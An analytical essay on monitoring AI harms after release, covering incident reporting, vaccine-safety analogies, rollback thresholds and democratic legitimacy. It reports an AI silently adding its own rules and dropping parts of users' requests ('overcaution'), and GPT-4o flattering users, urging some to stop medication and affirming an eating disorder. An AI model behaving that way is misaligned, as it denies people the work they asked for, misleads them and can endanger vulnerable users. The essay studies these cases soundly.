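Mengesha and colleagues also applied their framework to driverless cars from all companies. They found 537 incidents in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, while miles driven rose from about 57 million to 187 million. The rate therefore fell from 9.4 to about 5.4 incidents per million miles. They classified this as Mitigating, with a weight of 91%. They had high confidence in the incident counts because the data came from NHTSA.

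However, NHTSA raised its reporting thresholds in June 2025, so companies no longer had to report many minor incidents. At the 2024 rate, 187 million miles would have produced about 1,760 reports under the old rules. Suppose half of those incidents happened after the change and the new thresholds excluded 78% of that half, the share that Teoh and colleagues considered too minor for a police report. About 1,070 reports would remain, close to the actual 1,021.

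The new thresholds may well have excluded fewer incidents than that, but the rule change could still explain much of the fall even if the cars became no safer. An analyst could check by applying the new thresholds to the 2024 incidents, or by comparing only crashes with injuries or deployed airbags, which companies had to report both before and after the change.

An even more basic problem is that mileage is missing for most of Waymo's competitors, so no one can calculate their rates. NHTSA has planned a rule that could require companies to report miles and fleet sizes, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to propose rule codifying crash reporting requirements for automated driving*.

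### From reports to health records: the rotavirus vaccine

Vaccine safety researchers have an established way to deal with an unknown reporting rate. They use voluntary reports, such as those in VAERS, to identify a possible safety problem, then test for it in the health records of a known population, where they can find cases that nobody reported.

US regulators licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea in infants, in August 1998. By July 1999, VAERS had received 15 reports of vaccinated infants with intussusception, a dangerous condition in which one part of the bowel slides into another. Twelve of the infants had fallen ill within a week of a dose.

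That was no more than expected by chance. Doctors had given about 1.5 million doses, and about 51 in 100,000 infants normally developed the condition each year. The expected number of cases in the week after a dose was therefore 1.5 million × 7/365 × 51/100,000, or about 15. But VAERS receives reports of only some cases. If it had received reports of half of them, there would have been 24 cases, more than the expected 15.

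In July 1999, CDC advised doctors to postpone using the vaccine while researchers investigated, and the manufacturer withdrew it in October. A later analysis of the records of about 460,000 children in US health plans showed the risk much more clearly than the reports had. Three to seven days after the first dose, vaccinated children were about 30 times as likely to develop the condition as unvaccinated ones. Overall, the vaccine caused roughly one extra case per 11,000 vaccinated children.

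The health plans had records of which children had received the vaccine, when they received it, and which later needed treatment. They also had treatment records for unvaccinated children. Doctors recorded the condition whether or not they suspected the vaccine, so the researchers did not need to know what share of cases people had reported.

The researchers still needed the reports to know which of many possible illnesses to investigate. They also needed records that already existed, and CDC had been working with health plans since 1990 to make such studies possible.

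Reports can raise a signal that an AI system is causing harm, but the records needed to test it are mostly missing, because usually nobody can connect people's conversations with what happened to them afterwards. A suitable comparison group is also hard to find. People who confide in a chatbot may already be lonelier than those who don't, so finding more depression among them would not show that the chatbot caused it. Exposure is also harder to measure than for a vaccine dose, which has a date, because someone may use a chatbot every day for a year while the company repeatedly changes the model.

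The pharmacy chain is better placed than most to estimate harm rates because it has both the assistant's conversations and its own prescription records. With customers' consent, it could also ask hospitals about overdoses. If it introduced the assistant in a randomly chosen half of its branches first, it could compare the customers of both halves, including those who never used the assistant or reported anything. It would have to plan this before the launch.

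### What governments could collect

Stein and colleagues propose that governments request data from the companies that host AI models and those that build products with them. Their list, which they offer as a starting point, would mainly supply the missing exposure:

| Data | What it could add | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Number of users and total amount of use | Overall exposure | Too coarse for most questions |
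| Use by industry and region | Exposure in hospitals or in one country, for example | Could reveal business opportunities to competitors |
| Time when a model is unavailable | Harm to people and services that depend on it | Companies already have reasons to avoid interruptions |
| Purpose of requests, such as therapy or screening CVs | Exposure to a particular kind of harm | Commercially sensitive |
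| How much products let AI use tools, such as a web browser | Exposure to AI that acts on its own | May reveal how a product works |
| Anonymised conversations, with users' consent | Examples of failures and excessive reliance | Privacy, and people who consent may differ from the rest |
| Refused requests and closed accounts | The scale of misuse | Companies may look for misuse less carefully |
| Incident reports | Known harms | Cost, and disagreement over what counts |

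Governments could begin by asking companies to share data voluntarily, although the most willing companies may not be typical. They could also require the data by law. In Britain, the Digital Economy Act 2017 lets the Office for National Statistics require businesses to answer its surveys, and payment companies already send the office aggregate spending data. Stein and Dunlop add that regulators should make AI companies give approved outside researchers access.

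Counts of requests by purpose would probably be the most useful data. If every large chatbot company had counted the conversations in which users sought help with suicidal thoughts, Mengesha and colleagues would not have had to apply one figure from OpenAI to the whole industry.

The number of refused requests is the hardest to interpret. Like a count of reports, it can rise because more people attempt misuse or because the company has got better at detecting it. For models that anyone can download and run privately, there may be no company that could supply any of these figures.

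Most of this data would still not link a person's use of AI to what happened to them later. Stein and colleagues suggest combining it with economic statistics and surveys of affected people to infer causes, for example by comparing AI use and economic outcomes across regions. Such comparisons would provide much weaker evidence than the health records did about the rotavirus vaccine, because regions that use more AI also differ in wealth, industry and the age of their residents.

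Researchers could estimate the reporting rate directly, at least for harms that people notice, by surveying a random sample of the public about whether an AI system had harmed them and whether they had reported it.

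## Deciding when to act

Administrators usually have to decide what to do before anyone has a good estimate of the harm rate. OpenAI and Anthropic have both described such decisions in detail, after users complained about problems the companies' own tests had missed.

### The update that flattered people

On Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, which was then ChatGPT's standard model. The new version was sycophantic, which means it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes flattery and replies that validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act impulsively.

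Before OpenAI released the update, automated tests of its behaviour generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users, not sycophancy. In an A/B test, which compares two versions on real users, the small group who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of the experts who try out each model by hand said that it felt "slightly off", but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' ratings more weight than the experts' unease and released the update.

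User ratings were a poor way to detect the model's sycophancy. OpenAI had begun training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believes helped make the model too agreeable. Its A/B tests then relied partly on the same kind of rating. People who enjoy being flattered will press thumbs-up, so a model can pass such a test because it is sycophantic. An operator that trains a system on one measure needs a different measure to check the result.

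After the release, people mocked ChatGPT's replies on social media, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025). Dai and colleagues mention more alarming replies, some that encouraged people to stop taking their medication and others that endorsed conspiracy theories. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report about a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, which ChatGPT supplied. Tricks like this can show what a model can say, but not how often it says such things to people who are really ill.

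OpenAI watched the early signs for two days and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving acceptably. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. This quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday 28 April, four days after the release, OpenAI began restoring the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours.

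Dai and colleagues credit the reversal to the number of people who tweeted about the same problem. OpenAI says, more vaguely, that it monitored "early usage and internal signals, including user feedback". The public posts very probably mattered, but OpenAI also had ratings and usage data that outsiders never saw.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and did not mention the experts' doubts. It disclosed those doubts only in its second explanation, on 2 May, where it also promised to test for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a release even if the evidence was only qualitative. OpenAI also admitted that it had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. Users who noticed something strange therefore had no easy way to know that the model had changed.

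The rollback removed the worst of the flattery, but the growth in posts on r/ChatGPT suggests that people already relied emotionally on ChatGPT before the update.

### Three bugs in Claude

In early August 2025, users began complaining that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic could not at first distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, when they had become more frequent and persistent, and found three bugs. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* gives this history:

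| Bug | What it did | Started | Main fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong servers | Made answers from the model Sonnet 4 worse | 5 August | 4 September |
| Anthropic misconfigured some servers | Put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code | 25 August | 2 September |
| New code triggered a hidden fault in the software for Google's AI chips | Sometimes dropped the most likely next word | 25–26 August | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

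The first bug initially affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. A routine change on 29 August increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of people using Claude Code had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

A fault that affects a small share of requests can still affect a large share of people. Someone who sends 45 requests, each with an independent 0.8% chance of going wrong, has a 30% chance of at least one failure. In this case the failures also came in runs, because the follow-ups to a misdirected request usually went to the same wrong server. Some people therefore had repeated failures while others noticed nothing, and their conflicting reports made the problem look random.

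Anthropic's tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited when engineers could read conversations, especially ones that users had not submitted as feedback. An individual report was therefore valuable apart from any statistical use, because it could give an engineer a conversation to examine.

Complaints jumped on 29 August, but Anthropic did not immediately connect the increase with that day's change to its servers, which seemed routine. A dated list of every change, kept next to the daily number of complaints, would have made the connection easier to see. The pharmacy should keep such a list too, and include its supplier's changes.

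### Claude Code in 2026

In March 2026 users began complaining about Claude Code. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, reported on the complaints on 14 April. Nine days later Anthropic explained, in Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, that it had traced them to three changes to its products:

- On 4 March it reduced the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because long reasoning could make the program seem frozen. It reversed this on 7 April.
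- On 26 March it tried to speed up sessions that had been idle for over an hour by deleting Claude's old reasoning once. A bug deleted it again at every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April it told Claude to write at most 25 words between actions and usually at most 100 in a final answer. It reversed this on 20 April, after a broader set of tests found a 3% drop in performance on one of them.

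The first of these was a disagreement about values more than about facts. Anthropic's tests had correctly shown that less reasoning would make Claude slightly less capable and much faster. Users then told the company that they would rather have the capability, and no benchmark could have settled which mattered more to them.

The bug of 26 March got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic believes the bug also made people's usage allowances run out faster than expected. Clustering by content would probably have put "Claude keeps forgetting things" and "my allowance ran out" into separate groups. An analyst would have been more likely to link them by checking when each complaint began and which version people were using.

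After the 2025 bugs, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations. Half a year later, its evaluations again failed at first to reproduce the problems users described. This is a good reason to keep taking complaints seriously when the tests look fine, though it does not mean the earlier improvements were useless, because the new faults were in different software. Anthropic said that people who used its feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples made the repairs possible.

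Another dispute, in June 2026, was over safeguards that Anthropic had deliberately built into its model Fable 5. They made the model less effective at certain AI research tasks, and the affected users could not see when this was happening. Anthropic had disclosed the safeguards in the model's documentation, and researchers were furious. *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* (Dent, 2026) reported the company's retreat on 11 June. Anthropic apologised and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff".

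Hidden limits like these also damage later monitoring, because users who learn that a company secretly weakened its model's answers will suspect it of doing so again the next time they get a bad one. In November 2026, people again accused Claude of sabotaging their work (Pearl, 2026, *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’*). The founder of a dating company wrote that Claude had silently added rules to ignore users' skin-tone preferences. An Anthropic spokesman replied that Claude had not been trained to sabotage work, and that some reports looked like "overcaution", in which Claude sticks too rigidly to rules it made for itself during a long task. He also said that Anthropic had limited some of the newest model's AI research skills in training.

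Both sides may be describing the same events, since a user whose instructions were dropped without notice may not care whether anyone intended it. The dispute was unresolved at the end of November. Anthropic could settle it by publishing how often Claude leaves out part of a request without telling the user, and whether this happens more in AI research than in comparable work.

### Weighing the cost of acting against the cost of waiting

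In all these cases somebody had to act, or decline to act, on incomplete evidence. The decision depends on how bad the problem would be, how likely it is to be real and how easily the operator can undo the remedy. A simple rule combines them. Let *H* be the harm that an action would prevent if the problem is real, *C* the cost of the action and *p* the probability that the problem is real. Acting is better than doing nothing if:

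p × H > C, or p > C ÷ H

If a real problem would cause 100 units of harm and a rollback would cause 20, the operator should roll back once the probability that the problem is real passes 0.2. A permanent withdrawal that would cause 80 units of harm needs a probability above 0.8. The rollback causes less harm because the operator can restore the update if the alarm turns out to be false.

Operators often have a weaker but cheaper remedy as well, such as OpenAI's change to the system prompt. If it costs 5 and prevents 40% of the harm, these are the expected total costs:

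| Probability that the problem is real | Do nothing | Change the instructions | Roll back | Withdraw permanently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 11 | 20 | 80 |
| 20% | 20 | 17 | 20 | 80 |
| 30% | 30 | 23 | 20 | 80 |
| 90% | 90 | 59 | 20 | 80 |

Changing the instructions becomes worthwhile at 12.5%, and a rollback becomes the best option only above 25%. That second threshold is slightly higher than it would be if changing the instructions were not an option. Permanent withdrawal is never the best option here. The threshold of 0.8 matters only if a rollback is impossible, for example because every earlier version has the same fault.

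Past updates can supply a rough estimate of the probability that an update has a serious fault. Suppose 5% of updates have a serious fault, and that 80% of the faulty ones and 10% of the sound ones cause a burst of complaints. Out of 1,000 updates, 40 faulty and 95 sound ones would cause a burst. After a burst, the probability of a serious fault is therefore 40 in 135, or about 30%, which is enough for a rollback.

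But if people also complain loudly after 40% of sound updates, the probability is 40 in 420, or just under 10%. That is too low to justify either remedy in the table, but high enough to justify investigating. Anthropic had this kind of difficulty telling real complaints from ordinary ones. An operator can reduce the difficulty by recording, after every update, how much people complained and whether anything was wrong.

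**Whether to investigate first.** The table leaves out the option of waiting for better evidence. If the harm builds up at 10 units a day for ten days, and a one-day investigation would settle the matter with almost no effort, the operator should usually investigate first. If the problem is real, the total loss would then be 30 units, 10 from the day of harm and 20 from the rollback. At a 30% probability of a real problem, the expected loss is 9 units, compared with 20 for rolling back at once.

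If the investigation takes five days, the expected loss is 30% of 70, or 21, so rolling back first is slightly better. Anthropic needed over a week to find the cause of the March bug and longer to find the causes of the 2025 bugs. When faults are this hard to find, it makes sense to reverse the suspect change first and then look for the cause. Anthropic did something like this in 2025, when it reversed the third change on Sonnet 4 "out of an abundance of caution", although it had not managed to reproduce the bug there.

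The company bears the loss from a rollback, while most of the harm usually falls on other people. A company that counts only the 25 units of damage to its own reputation would wait until the probability reached 20 ÷ 25, or 0.8, instead of 20 ÷ 100, or 0.2. It could do this without being dishonest, because it may have no measure of the other 75 units. This is an argument for letting someone outside the company approve the action thresholds.

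Nobody can measure such costs exactly, and reasonable people will disagree about how many annoyed customers equal one injury. They will still think about it more clearly before an alarm than during one, when the people deciding may have spent months on the update. The pharmacy could begin with thresholds like these and adjust them once it knows how many false alarms they cause:

| Finding | Required action | Deadline |
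|---|---|---|
| One confirmed wrong dose that could seriously injure someone | Stop the assistant from answering dose questions about that medicine | One hour |
| Three unconfirmed reports about the same medicine in a week | Have a pharmacist read the conversations | Next working day |
| Reports per conversation double in a week | Compare the date with the list of changes and read a random sample of conversations | Two working days |
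| After an update, staff confirm wrong doses in more than 1 in 1,000 dose conversations | Return to the previous version | Same day |

Two of these findings require only an investigation. Staff should be free to act sooner than the table requires. OpenAI's experts were right when they said the model felt slightly off, even though they could not have pointed to any threshold.

### When one report is enough

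The same rule explains why a single report can be enough to act on. If an answer could contribute to someone's death, and we value preventing that at 10,000 units, an action with a downside of 20 units is worthwhile at a probability of 0.2%. One credible report easily raises the probability above that. A permanent withdrawal with a downside of 5,000 units would still need a probability of 50%.

Williams and Scurrell mention a voice assistant that told a ten-year-old in 2021 to touch a coin to a live plug. The company doesn't need a second report before acting, because the danger is obvious from the words alone and it can check whether the assistant said them and would say them again.

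Deaths after long conversations with a chatbot are harder to judge. In February 2024 a 14-year-old boy died by suicide after becoming attached to an AI companion. Williams and Scurrell say the companion had ignored his suicidal thoughts, though later in their paper they describe claims of this kind as allegations. His mother sued Character.AI, the company behind the companion, that October. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had confided in ChatGPT sued OpenAI after his suicide.

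A user's suicide is, on its own, weak evidence that a chatbot caused it. A service with hundreds of millions of users will have some who die by suicide however well the chatbot behaves, and many people turn to a chatbot because they are already in distress. But uncertainty about the cause is only a weak reason for the company not to act, because it can recognize a bad answer without knowing what caused the death. If a transcript shows a chatbot discouraging a suicidal child from seeking help, the company has found a fault that could affect other children, whether or not it contributed to that child's death.

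The right response to one serious report is usually quick and narrow. The company can preserve the conversation, check that it is genuine, test whether the model still answers the same way, and restrict that behaviour while it investigates. It should also search its logs for similar conversations. Closing the whole service would need much stronger evidence, because it could take help away from other people.

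Both companies made changes. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the parents sued. Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025, 21 months after the boy's death and 13 months after the lawsuit. Politicians, regulators and journalists were also pressing both companies by then, so nobody can say how much the lawsuits contributed. Lawsuits are a slow way to report harm, and only families who can find a lawyer and are willing to relive the death in court can bring them.

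### Does aggregation make companies act?

Dai and colleagues base their claim that high-level action requires aggregation on a few successful examples. Together with the other cases, these support a more limited conclusion:

| Case | Who combined the reports | What followed | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| US consumer finance complaints | Academics, among others | Companies had to answer each complaint | How often complaints led to an investigation |
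| Vaccine side effects | US health agencies | Investigations and warnings | How soon other evidence would have led there |
| RegretsReporter | Mozilla | Public statements from YouTube | Whether YouTube changed its algorithm |
| FairFare | Researchers working with drivers | Drivers organised, and legislation changed | How much the legislation owed to the data |
| GPT-4o | Social media users, informally | A rollback after four days | How much OpenAI relied on its own data |
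| Claude Code | Anthropic | Three reversals or repairs | Whether better analysis would have been quicker |

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint on to the company involved. This helps a customer who wants a wrong charge removed, but a bank could settle 1,000 such complaints one by one and keep the practice that caused them. Academics have found worrying trends by analysing the complaints together, so Dai and colleagues are right that the bureau focuses on single cases by choice, not because of a limitation in the data.

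The researchers' statement that they know of no enforcement or legislation arising from the database does not establish that the complaints had no wider effect. The bureau has long said that it uses complaints to supervise companies and enforce the law, and an investigator can choose a target because of complaints without ever announcing it.

A monitoring system can respond to individual reports and also look for patterns across them. For example, a pharmacy can correct one customer's dose today and include that report in next month's analysis. If it did only the analysis, the customer might reasonably wonder why they had bothered to report.

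Volunteers used Mozilla's browser extension RegretsReporter in 2020 and 2021 to report YouTube videos they regretted watching. According to Dai and colleagues, the reports showed that YouTube's own recommendations were responsible for a disproportionate share of these videos, some of which broke the site's rules, and that non-English speakers were affected most. No single viewer could have discovered either pattern.

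The volunteers who installed the extension were probably not typical viewers, and they decided for themselves what counted as a regret. The project's data is therefore better evidence of a pattern among those volunteers than of a rate for everyone on YouTube. YouTube never said whether it changed its algorithm in response, so any later improvement could have had another cause.

The FairFare project investigated what rideshare drivers earned on average and whether companies were underpaying them. A driver who sees only their own fares can suspect unfair pay, but pooled figures make it harder for a company to dismiss the complaint as one bad week. Dai and colleagues report that the results also helped drivers organise. The effect on legislation is harder to isolate, because laws usually have many causes and drivers who were already organising might have won some changes without the figures.

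RegretsReporter and FairFare were both designed to measure something specific. They are good evidence that statistics can strengthen a complaint people already have, but weaker evidence that a general reporting channel will lead to action on unexpected problems.

The GPT-4o case is also an awkward example. If likes and reposts on Twitter count as aggregation, almost any popular complaint has been aggregated, and the claim that successful complaints were aggregated becomes nearly impossible to refute. The weaker response to Reddit's stories of "spiritual delusions" also has a simpler explanation. OpenAI could fix the flattery by restoring an old model, but it had no such fix for delusions that had developed over weeks. Dai and colleagues acknowledge this explanation, and the rule above predicts it.

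In Anthropic's cases, the growing number of complaints led the company to investigate, and detailed individual reports helped engineers find the faults. The lawsuits over deaths linked to chatbots each began with one family. Aggregation seems most useful when a single case is easy to dismiss, as with a slightly worse answer or a low fare. It matters less when one case is shocking enough by itself. In either situation, someone must have the power and a reason to act.

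### When the findings lead nowhere

An operator can decline to fix a problem that the findings reveal, whoever runs the reporting channel. A partial remedy is a duty to act or explain. When reports reach an action threshold, the operator must make the promised change by a fixed date or state in writing why it will not. The explanation should go to someone who can challenge it, such as a regulator or, if the operator is the pharmacy's supplier, the pharmacy. The operator could still make a bad decision, but staying silent would no longer be its easiest option.

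Foundations pay for many outside audits, and grants often end while the system being studied is still in use. UberCheats, a browser extension that journalists once praised, no longer exists. FairFare grew out of an earlier project called DriversSeat, and Dai and colleagues could not tell whether anyone ever used the data from before the change. Such a gap seriously weakens a method that depends on comparing one year with the next.

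An outside administrator should therefore decide at the start who will take over its data, and ask reporters for permission to transfer it. It should also budget for maintenance, because a browser extension can stop working when the website changes. If it has money for only one year, it would do better to study one well-defined question, as Mozilla did, than to open a general channel it will soon have to abandon.

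**Nobody tells users what happened to their reports.** Anthropic published its explanation of the Claude Code problems seven weeks after the first of the three changes. Until then, users could not tell whether the company disbelieved their complaints, was working on them or had already fixed part of the problem. People who hear nothing may stop reporting, and the drop in reports can then look like an improvement.

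The pharmacy could tell each reporter whether staff confirmed the fault, what they changed and when. If it decided not to act, it should say that too. It could also invite the same people to try the corrected assistant, since they know what went wrong. For a problem that many people reported, a public notice takes less work than individual replies and also reaches people who noticed the fault but never complained.

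### Checking that a fix worked

A drop in complaints after a fix is weak evidence that the fix worked. Companies tend to act when complaints peak, and complaints usually fall after a peak anyway as people lose interest, find a workaround or switch to another product.

To check a correction, staff should first run the reported requests several times on both the old version and the new one. If the old version does not produce the fault, they have not reproduced the problem and cannot conclude that they have solved it. They should also try new wordings, because a narrow correction may work only for the examples people sent.

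After that, they need a sample of ordinary conversations. Suppose the pharmacy's assistant gave a wrong dose in 1% of conversations about doses. Staff apply a fix, check 300 new conversations and find no wrong doses. Even if the fix had done nothing, there would be about a 5% chance of finding none (0.99 to the power of 300). The result therefore shows little more than that the assistant has not become worse. To show with similar confidence that the rate is now below 0.1%, staff would have to check about 3,000 conversations and find no wrong doses.

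A gradual release makes the comparison fairer. The pharmacy could give the new version to a randomly chosen tenth of its customers and compare them with the rest over the same days, so that a news story or a seasonal illness would affect both groups. If the fault is dangerous, the pharmacy should not leave the other customers with the faulty version just to complete the experiment. It could switch off dose questions for them in the meantime and test the new version on saved conversations.

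After the 2026 complaints, Anthropic said it would use gradual releases, a broader set of tests and waiting periods for any change that might make Claude less capable. It also said that more of its staff would use the public version of Claude Code. That is an easy and sensible change, because using the internal version had made one of the bugs harder to notice.

The operator also has to check that the fix has reached everyone. In 2025 Anthropic deployed its fixes, monitored them for five days and declared the incident resolved on 17 September, according to its *Model output quality* (2025). The corrected routing was then still being rolled out to customers who used Claude through Amazon. The bug had affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests there, so few people would have noticed it.

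Old faults can also come back. In December 2024 Anthropic's engineers found that Claude sometimes dropped the most likely next word, and they added a workaround. They removed the workaround in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. Removing it exposed a deeper bug, which became the third of that summer's faults. An operator can guard against this by turning every confirmed report into a permanent test and running it before each update, even updates that seem unrelated to the original problem.

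## Whether oversight after release makes AI governance more democratic

In August 2025 OpenAI briefly restored GPT-4o after users protested, and in April 2026 Anthropic reversed a change to Claude Code that users disliked. Both companies were free to refuse. Dai and colleagues argue that the people an AI system affects deserve a way to make such objections count. They think research on "democratic" AI has concentrated on public input during development, and that reporting after release supplies what it leaves out. Written out in full, their argument has five steps:

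1. The operators of important AI systems hold power comparable to that of a government.
2. Such power is legitimate only while the people subject to it continue to consent.
3. Input before release cannot express an objection to conduct that nobody has seen yet.
4. People therefore need a collective way to object after release.
5. Aggregated individual reporting provides one.

Dai and colleagues also say that operators can't fully understand their own systems without hearing from the people who use them. That is a good reason to collect reports, but it has little to do with democracy, since accurate reports also help a dictator govern more competently. Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, distinguish arguments about better outcomes from arguments about how people with power should treat everyone else. Only the second kind would give a company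 a reason to listen to users even if doing so did not improve the product.

*Democratizing AI*, an essay from New Global Politics, says that democracy is about fair and equal ways of making collective decisions. Making AI widely available is not democracy by that standard, and a complaints form would have difficulty meeting it.

### Asking the public beforehand

In 2023 Anthropic and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans proposed principles for a chatbot and voted on each other's proposals, and Anthropic trained a test model on the results. Participants could raise their own subjects, but Anthropic decided how to turn their votes into a list of principles and what to do with the model.

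OpenAI gave its participants less control over the agenda. Its *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each person read 5 to 20 prompts that OpenAI had chosen and ranked four possible answers to each. OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. Participants agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time, and disagreed with it mostly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

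A researcher and an AI model separately turned the disagreements into proposed changes. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. It did not check with the participants that the final proposals matched what they had meant, and it acknowledges "legitimacy concerns" about using so many automated steps. *Going public* (2023), a study of public participation in commercial AI labs, had already found that participants had no decision-making power.

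Survey participants also ranked answers to invented prompts, which gave them no way to object to the company's decisions. For example, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in the same month it published the survey.

Still, people can object to conduct before they have seen it by supporting a rule against it. When OpenAI released its flattering update in April 2025, its Model Spec already had a rule against sycophancy, but nobody outside the company could know beforehand that the new model would break it. People may also change their minds about a rule after living with it. The third step of the argument therefore holds in a weaker form. Input before release can set a standard, but it can't establish whether the system meets that standard or whether people still want it.

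In practice, public input before and after release overlaps. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company revises the Model Spec as it learns from real use and feedback, so people surveyed about the next version are partly judging the last one.

Reporting after release can't replace earlier consultation. Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024) point out in *Beyond Participatory AI* that real control would include the option of refusing a system altogether, which participants seldom have. A complaint after release comes too late for refusal, and if a company has let anyone download a model, it can't take the copies back, however many people report harm.

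### Whether AI companies govern anyone

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich is the best-known critic of the comparison with government. In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2022), he argues that broad public participation in AI answers no real demand for legitimacy, duplicates existing institutions and uses so many resources that it causes injustice. He also thinks it creates its own moral blind spots and is the wrong remedy for the injustices that prompt people to call for it.

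In Maas and Moreno Inglés's account of the first objection, Himmelreich thinks participation is worth its drawbacks where power is coercive, where it has pervasive effects on people's lives, or where people are bound together in a cooperative system. He denies that AI adds any of these conditions. Courts were already coercive before they used algorithms to help decide on bail, and a chatbot company can't tax or imprison anyone.

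Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that AI does coerce people, in the sense that nobody in a modern society can opt out of it. This stretches the word too far, since opting out of electricity is also almost impossible and we don't usually say that power stations coerce us. Their better reply is that developers build values into a system, for example when they choose a definition of fairness, so we can't attribute its effects only to the institution that uses it. Wielinga and Buijsman add that search engines and social networks could not affect so many people without their algorithms. They also mention systems that governments use to detect benefit fraud or classify job-seekers, which seem to meet Himmelreich's own test of coercion.

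So the first step holds for some systems and not for others. A useful question is how much it would cost someone to avoid the operator's decisions:

- Someone whom a welfare agency's algorithm flags for fraud can't choose another agency.
- A loan applicant can normally try another bank, but not if several banks use the same algorithm.
- A ChatGPT user can switch to a competitor, although someone who relied on GPT-4o could not get the same model elsewhere.
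- A pharmacy customer can ignore the assistant and ask a pharmacist, as long as the chain still employs enough of them.

Where good alternatives exist, a company could reasonably answer that dissatisfied users can leave. But people who never chose the system can't leave it. A patient, for example, can't cancel a hospital's subscription to an AI scribe. A company that loses 10,000 customers also may not know whether they left because of its safety record or its prices.

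Himmelreich's other objections are weaker against reporting than against participation in general. A report takes a few minutes, and people send one only when something has gone wrong, whereas a design workshop can take days. Reporting would largely duplicate existing systems for cars, but not for chatbots. Himmelreich concludes that AI needs more democratic administration, not more participation, and a regulator that had to answer the public's reports would arguably be an example. *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues, 2025) warns against dismissing the idea of democratizing AI too early, while granting that it may have drawbacks.

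### What Locke's consent supports

Dai and colleagues say that legitimacy depends on the ability to revoke consent, and cite John Locke in a footnote. In the *Second Treatise* (1689), Locke says a legislature holds its power in trust. If it betrays that trust, power returns to the people, who may place it wherever they think safest. On this view, people can withdraw their consent, as Dai and colleagues' argument requires.

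But Locke reserves the people's supreme power for emergencies rather than regular feedback, so a month of worse answers from Claude would not justify using it. He writes that this power "can never take place till the Government be dissolved", and he expects people to put up with great mistakes and many bad laws before then. Anyone with an ordinary grievance should go to court, and has no right to use force while the law still offers a remedy.

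Locke helps explain why reports should be combined. He thinks a few oppressed people can't move the rest to resist, because the rest don't feel that the matter concerns them. This changes when the harm reaches the majority, or when the treatment of a few sets a precedent that seems to threaten everyone. People act when "a long train of Abuses" lets them see where their rulers are heading. Citizens can often see such a pattern because laws and arrests are largely public, but a chatbot's mistakes happen in private conversations, so somebody has to collect them before anyone can see the pattern.

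Locke also asks who should judge whether rulers have betrayed their trust. He answers that no one on earth can judge between a people and its legislature. An AI company that administers its own reporting is in much the same position as those rulers, since it decides whether the complaints against it are justified. Unlike Locke's rulers, it is subject to courts and regulators that could decide instead.

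Part of Locke's theory supports the companies' position. He held that even someone travelling on a country's roads tacitly consents to obey its laws while there. By that standard, anyone who opens ChatGPT consents to the company's rules and can withdraw that consent by closing it. The consent argument against the companies is therefore strongest for people who don't use the system.

### Whether reports add up to a general will

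Rousseau supports continuing consent more directly. In *The Social Contract* (1762), he writes that an arbitrary government could be legitimate only if each generation were free to accept or reject it, but then it would no longer be arbitrary.

Dai and colleagues borrow a different idea from Rousseau, suggesting that aggregated reports could "develop and shape" the general will out of many individual wills. This is difficult to reconcile with his chapter *Whether the General Will Is Fallible*, which distinguishes the general will, concerned only with the common interest, from the will of all, the sum of what people want for themselves. A collection of complaints looks much more like the will of all.

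Rousseau says that if we take away the pluses and minuses that cancel out among private wills, the general will remains as "the sum of the differences". This works only if the sum includes both sides in proportion to their numbers. Suppose 1,000 customers want the pharmacy's assistant to give longer warnings about side effects and 1,000 want shorter ones. If they all voted, they would cancel out. But if 10% of those who want shorter warnings complain and only 2% of those who want longer ones do, the pharmacy gets 100 complaints against 20. The sum of the differences is then 80 in favour of shorter warnings, although customers are evenly divided.

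He also requires that citizens have adequate information and decide without conferring, so that factions do not form. People who report privately meet the second condition fairly well, and certainly better than people who complain on social media. A campaign such as Keep4o is close to what he means by a faction, because its members share a will that is only a particular will in relation to everyone else.

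It is also unclear whose general will this would be. Rousseau attributed the general will to a people united under common laws, but ChatGPT's users and the people its answers affect live all over the world and have made no collective agreement.

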